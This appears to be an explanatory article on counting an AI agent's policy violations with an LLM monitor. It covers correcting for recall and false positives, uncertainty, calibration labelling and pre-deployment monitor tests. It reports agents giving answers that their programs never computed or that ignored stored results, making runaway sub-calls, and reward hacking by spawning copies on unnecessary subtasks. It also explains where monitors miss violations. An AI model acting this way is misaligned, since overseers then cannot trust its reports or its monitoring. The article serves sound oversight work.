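A model that can run a program may still answer without running one. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports that the parent agent sometimes did this, mostly on longer texts, where it seemed to treat the question as a search for one fact, although the paper says elsewhere that every run wrote a script. An answer given without a program contains a number that no program in the log printed or stored.

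The program can also compute a total that never reaches the user. In one of Wang's examples, Kimi K2 stored a count of 5 and then returned the line of code that would have printed it. In one run, Qwen3-Coder built a complete list of pairs, discarded it, made more sub-calls, and then gave an answer that didn't use the stored results. When Zhang and colleagues prepared Qwen3-Coder's runs as training data for a smaller model, they found that 16% of turns misused the command for giving a final answer.

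The company can prevent most of this by having its software read the total from the program's variable and ignore any number in the model's text. It should also check how the variable got its value. A model can write `total = 12` without counting anything, and the log will then show a typed number instead of a calculation from the verdicts.

### Redundant calls

Some models delegate far too much. On one simple task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls where GPT-5 made about ten, and Zhang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions. DeepSeek took more than 12 minutes to answer which of two labels was more common, because it kept checking answers it already had. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Claude Opus 4.6 spent more than $300 on a 100-question test by starting huge numbers of copies of itself, and it still overcounted.

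In the log, the same refund appears in call after call, or the calls far outnumber the items. The refund program should need 40 sub-calls, plus a few for answers it couldn't read. A limit of 100 would stop a runaway session early, and the program could reuse a stored verdict whenever the model rechecks a refund.

Repeated calls can also change the total. If a program adds one to a counter whenever a sub-call reports a violation, three calls that flag refund R041 add three violations. A table with one verdict per refund avoids this.

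### Training models to delegate

Models learn to write code from vast numbers of examples, but they have had little practice dividing up a long text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* gave several models only two tools, one for reading part of a document and one for starting a copy of themselves on a subtask. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read everything themselves and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a copy.

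Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only about 1,000 successful runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder. The runs came from tasks unrelated to the four benchmarks used for testing. The training improved Qwen3-8B's performance as a recursive language model by a median of 28.3% across those benchmarks, and the model ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* taught a 35-billion-parameter model to keep halving a document until each part was small enough for one copy of the model to read. The copies then passed their results back up. One training question asks how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without. Each copy has to return both counts for every section in its part, because a section may continue in another copy's part and the total can't be worked out from only which count was larger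 in each part.

With only 8,000 tokens of context per copy, the model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on long OOLONG texts, but it scored only 0.40 to 0.45 on counting questions at every length.

The copies had no code tool, so they had to add the partial counts themselves. Splitting 320,000 tokens into parts of at most 8,000 gives at least 40 parts, and merging 40 parts two at a time takes 39 additions. If each addition were right 99% of the time, all 39 would be right only 68% of the time. A program would get every addition right, but wrong labels are another source of error, according to the paper.

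Gandhi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Their agents could write code and start copies of themselves. On OOLONG's real transcripts, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to delegate scored 0.320, compared with 0.203 for the same model trained to work alone. The higher score is close to those of some much larger models from 2025, such as 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4. The advantage remained at 175,000 tokens, where the scores were 0.249 and 0.129, even though the training texts were no longer than about 60,000 tokens.

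Each agent's reward depended on its own success and on that of the copies it started:

reward = own success + 0.4 × (average success of its copies)

Another model judged whether the copies had succeeded. An agent whose own answer was right and whose copies succeeded half the time would receive 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

In an experiment on the crafting tasks, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful copies instead of the average. The model learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the actual tasks collapsed after about 40 training steps.

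## Measuring the monitor's errors and correcting the total

A program adds verdicts exactly, but the total can still be wrong if some verdicts are wrong. Suppose 12 of 400 refunds are violations, and a monitor judges each refund separately with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. On average, it flags 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 of the violations and 388 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8 of the compliant refunds, so the program reports about 19 violations instead of 12. A company that knows both error rates can estimate the true number from the number of flags.

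### From flags to violations

Let θ be the true share of refunds that break the rule, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of refunds that the monitor flags, p, combines caught violations and false alarms:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the refund transcript, p is 19.16 / 400 = 4.79%, so θ = (0.0479 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.03, or 12 refunds in 400. The formula gives the number of refunds but doesn't identify which flags are false.

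Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when r equals f, because the test then flags people with and without the disease equally often. When r is only slightly larger than f, a small change in the number of flags produces a much larger change in the corrected count. With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, the difference is 0.2, so each extra flag adds five violations to the corrected count.

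When violations are rare, false positives distort the raw total more than misses do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate daily how many views go to content that breaks its rules. They approximate the relative error of the uncorrected rate as

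f/θ − (1 − r + f)

For the refunds this is 0.67 − 0.07, so the raw count is 60% too high. Perfect recall would raise the error to 65%, while removing the false positives would leave the count 5% too low.

Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts for few false positives while keeping recall above a minimum. A company that mainly wants to catch dangerous actions would favour recall, so it may need a separate setting for counting. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and its rule of thumb is to correct it once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For the refund monitor, f is four times that threshold.

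### How uncertain the corrected count is

The correction gives 12 on average, but the number of flags varies by chance. If the verdicts are independent, its variance is

12 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 388 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 8.2

That is a standard deviation of 2.9 flags, or 3.1 violations after dividing by 0.93.

The company also has to estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, which is a set of items that people have labelled. If it measures f on 500 compliant refunds, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.63 percentage points. Each percentage point of error in f shifts the corrected count by about 4.2 violations, so this adds a second source of uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 violations. Together, the two sources give a standard deviation of √(3.1² + 2.6²) ≈ 4. Measuring recall on 100 violations would add almost no further uncertainty.

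A 95% interval for the corrected count therefore runs from about 4 to 20. The transcript needs a review, but by the normal approximation, the corrected count exceeds the review threshold of 10 only about 69% of the time. The raw count of flags would trigger a review almost every time, but it would also trigger one about two times in three for a transcript with only four violations.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general variance formula. With n judged items, and a calibration sample of m₀ compliant and m₁ violating items, it is

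Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

For the refund transcript, this formula gives a standard deviation of about 5.3 violations instead of 4. It treats the 400 refunds as a sample of the agent's work in general, so it includes chance variation in how many violations a session contains. The larger figure applies if the company wants to know how often the agent breaks the rule, and the smaller one if it wants to know how many violations this transcript contains.

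More transcripts reduce only part of the uncertainty. In 1,000 such sessions, with 12,000 violations, chance variation in the flags has a standard deviation of about 100 violations. The error from the 500 calibration refunds grows with the total and reaches about 2,600 violations. The company would have to label 50,000 compliant refunds to reduce this error to 260.

Judging fewer compliant items helps more. If code first removes refunds of $200 or less, only 28 compliant refunds are left for the monitor to wrongly flag. With the same error rates, the standard deviation falls from 4 to about 1.2, and the corrected count triggers the review well over 90% of the time. But the company must then measure the false positive rate on refunds above $200, because an overall rate of 2% could mean a rate of up to 28% on these refunds if smaller ones cause almost no false alarms.

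### Labelling the calibration sample

The calibration sample should come from the agent's real work, and random selection is the simplest way to make it representative. Pinterest draws its validation items with the same random procedure as its daily sample, because error rates may differ between popular, risky and ordinary content.

A random sample of refunds contains about 32 compliant refunds per violation. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for choosing how many of each to include, and here it gives a ratio of about 13 to 1. Minimising their variance formula directly gives about 21 to 1, because the rule uses the inflated flag rate in place of the true rate. A random sample is therefore reasonably efficient here if it is large enough to contain some violations.

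People make mistakes in these labels too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

Such misses are more likely when violations are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) describe this effect among human labelers in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In their field experiment, balanced feedback and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels both reduced misses.

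A few wrong labels can greatly change the correction. Suppose reviewers overlook five violations among the 500 refunds they label compliant. The monitor will probably flag those five, and the company will record the flags as false positives. The measured false positive rate rises from 2% to about 2.9%, and the corrected count falls from 12 to 8. It makes sense to have a second person review every refund that the monitor flags but the first reviewer labels compliant.

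### When the error rates change

The correction works only if the monitor makes errors at the same rates in use as in the calibration sample. If the false positive rate in use is 3% instead of 2%, the corrected count averages 16. If it is 1%, the corrected count averages 8, and the company would usually skip the review.

Recall can change as well, and monitors often miss more in long transcripts. If the company measures 95% recall on short transcripts but recall is 80% on this one, the corrected count averages about 10. Calibrating separately for each range of transcript lengths would reduce this error but require more labels.

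Comparisons between two agents are especially risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

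The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The difference between r and f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the corrected difference between the models was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. These judgments were unusually poor, but the same problem occurred on maths questions. The judge's quality there didn't differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

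A company that updates its agent could make the same mistake. If the new version explains its refunds differently, the monitor may misread more of them, and in the corrected total this would look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's error rates with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

This correction still works if only the violation rate changes. The same formula applies whether 3% or 10% of refunds break the rule, as long as the monitor still catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant refunds.

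### Very rare violations

The rarer violations are, the more accurately the company needs to know the false positive rate. If one item in 1,000 is a violation and the monitor wrongly flags one compliant item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false.

An antibody study in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), 50 of 3,330 people tested positive, and the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people without antibodies. The correction gives an infection rate of about 1.1%. But 2 in 401 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.8%. That rate would produce about 60 false positives, more than the study's 50 positives. The paper concludes that the study was inconclusive.

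Allowing the error rates to vary widens the range further. The study's interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) calculates a wider interval, 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because the test's accuracy may vary between laboratories. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) recommend models that include this kind of variation.

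The corrected count can also be negative. The refund monitor should produce about eight false alarms in 400 refunds, so if it raises only six flags, the formula gives −2. Replacing a negative count with zero is sensible when reporting on one session, but not before adding up many sessions. A thousand sessions without any violations would then show a total of roughly 1,200, because negative errors would no longer cancel the positive ones.

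When the monitor flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, however many violations there are. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic check raised no flags, but human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a possible bug in 125. But the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores or notes. The software failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. A company should therefore measure recall on the final output of its whole system, as well as on the model's answers.

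### One mistake repeated many times

The standard deviation of 4 depends on the false alarms being independent. Suppose the compliant refunds come in groups of eight with the same wording, and the monitor misreads either a whole group or none of it. The false positive rate is still 2%, but the standard deviation of the corrected count rises to more than 8. About 37% of transcripts have no false alarms and a corrected count of around 4. Another 37% have eight false alarms and a corrected count of around 12. Most of the rest have 16 or more false alarms and a corrected count of at least 21.

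The company can allow for this by treating related refunds as a group when it calculates the interval. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculates the corrected total each time and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to correct GPT-5.4's classifications of 65,704 pairs taken from different reviews of 82 scientific papers. The program drew whole papers instead of single pairs and varied the error rates measured on 164 calibration pairs. It still assumed the same error rates for all pairs.

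A majority vote over repeated runs doesn't remove a misread rule. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that n votes are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6.

Different models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open-weight models reduced this correlation but made the panel slightly less accurate than the three strong judges alone.

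In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 independent votes on a language task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those shared mistakes came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often. People also disagree about many items in this task, so monitors may share fewer errors when they apply a clearly worded rule. Peng and colleagues found much less overlap between leading judges on coding transcripts. Even so, agreement among monitors can't replace human labels.

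### Checking the flags and auditing the rest

For a single transcript, the best alternative to the correction is to have a person check every flag. The refund monitor raises about 19 flags, and reading 19 records takes far less work than labelling 500. If the person judges them correctly, only the real violations remain, 11.4 on average. Dividing by the recall gives 12 again, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 instead of 4.

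The division also raises the chance of triggering the review from 88% to 98%, because 10 confirmed violations become 10.5. But it also triggers an unnecessary review in 60% of transcripts that contain exactly 10 violations. A company that considers a missed review worse than an unnecessary one would probably accept this.

Checking flagged items doesn't reveal the violations the monitor missed, so the company also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged items. For a single transcript, such an audit gives only weak evidence. If a person reads 100 of the 381 unflagged refunds and finds no violations, as many as nine could remain among the other 281 at the usual 95% confidence level. In the running example, a person could avoid statistics by reading all 40 refunds above $200.

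Many rules have no such filter, so the company has to combine audits from many sessions. It can audit suspicious items more often if it weights the results. If people read one unflagged refund in 100, each violation they find there counts as 100. Dobi and colleagues use this sampling for Pinterest, with risk scores from other models. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but one heavily weighted violation can change it a lot, so Pinterest has experts check the most influential cases before accepting a sudden increase.

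### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the two error rates and measures the total bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for combining a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

share flagged among all items + average of (human label − monitor's label) in the sample

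where a violation counts as 1 and a compliant item as 0. Suppose the monitor flags 4.79% of 400,000 refunds. People label 1,000 of them at random and find 30 violations, while the monitor flagged 48 of the same 1,000. The monitor's rate is 1.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 2.99%, or about 12,000 violations.

The method makes no assumptions about how the monitor errs, but the labelled items must be a random sample of the items the company wants to count. A tuned version, often called PPI++, multiplies the monitor's labels by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. The best weight for the refund monitor is about 0.59, roughly the share of its flags that are correct. A useless monitor would get a weight near zero, so the estimate would depend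 on the human labels alone.

With 1,000 random labels, the variance formulas give these standard deviations for the total of 12,000:

| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | about 2,160 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 1,940 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 1,810 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | about 1,440 |

The monitor saves a moderate amount of human labelling. With the tuned method, about 1,000 human labels give the same precision as 2,200 without the monitor. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to improve on human labels alone. If 3% of items are violations and the judge is equally accurate on violating and compliant items, it must be right about 97% of the time.

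This ranking of the methods agrees with a proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers people had preferred, and used 10% of the human choices for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the tuned method. These judges were only moderately better than guessing. The refund monitor is much more accurate, so the company's choice of method matters less.

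Rogan-Gladen works better when the violation rate changes. Suppose 10% of refunds broke the rule when the company labelled its sample. The monitor's rate would be only 1.3 points too high, because it missed more violations. Applying that difference to a transcript with a 3% violation rate gives a count of 14 instead of 12, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 12. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. A company that labels a new random sample every month can avoid this problem and apply the difference, which is the more precise method.

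Neither method handles very rare cases well. In the sample of 1,000, the expected number of missed violations is 1.5, and about 22% of such samples would contain none. The calculated interval would then be too narrow. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops a related method that adapts which items people label. It reports that, on a rare-event dataset, the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

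### Testing a monitor before deployment

To measure the errors, a company can insert known violations into otherwise compliant transcripts and compare the monitor's counts with the correct ones. It should vary the number of refunds and the length of the text separately:

| | 300 tokens per refund | 1,200 tokens per refund |
|---|---|---|
| 100 refunds | 30,000 tokens | 120,000 tokens |
| 400 refunds | 120,000 tokens | 480,000 tokens |

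If the monitor does worse on 400 short records than on 100 long ones of the same total length, the number of records is the problem, and smaller batches should help. The extra text in the long records should come from real agent work, not repeated filler. Some transcripts should contain no violations, and others should contain 10 or 11, just below and just above the threshold for requiring a review.

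Several results are worth recording:

- **Average error.** This shows whether the counts tend to be too high or too low. Counts of 9 and 15 for transcripts with 12 violations have an average error of zero, so the company also needs the average size of the errors.
- **Exact matches.** The share of transcripts with exactly the right count, and the share with the right decision about a review.
- **Recall by position.** The company should place violations at the beginning, middle and end of the transcripts.
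- **False positive rate.** *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors, reports the share of misbehaviour missed and the share of harmless behaviour flagged as separate figures, because a monitor can improve one at the expense of the other.
- **Invalid answers.** Refusals, unreadable answers and missing records should count as failures, not as zeros.

A small test can't establish very high recall. A monitor that misses 10% of violations has a 0.9^30 ≈ 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. More generally, if a monitor misses nothing in n independent trials, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 30 trials allows a miss rate near 10%, which is too high for the refund company's threshold.

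To show that recall is at least 97%, the company needs 99 trials without a miss, or about 160 with one miss. To show this separately for the beginning, middle and end of a transcript, it needs about 300 trials in total without a miss. The trials also have to be different, because 30 copies of the same violation mostly test whether the monitor can recognize that one case.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the monitor flags none of 300 compliant refunds, its false positive rate could still be 1%, which would mean about four false violations in the refund transcript. The company would need to test nearly 1,200 compliant refunds without a false alarm to show that the monitor averages fewer than one false violation per transcript. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the wording of a rule, since any of these can change the error rates.
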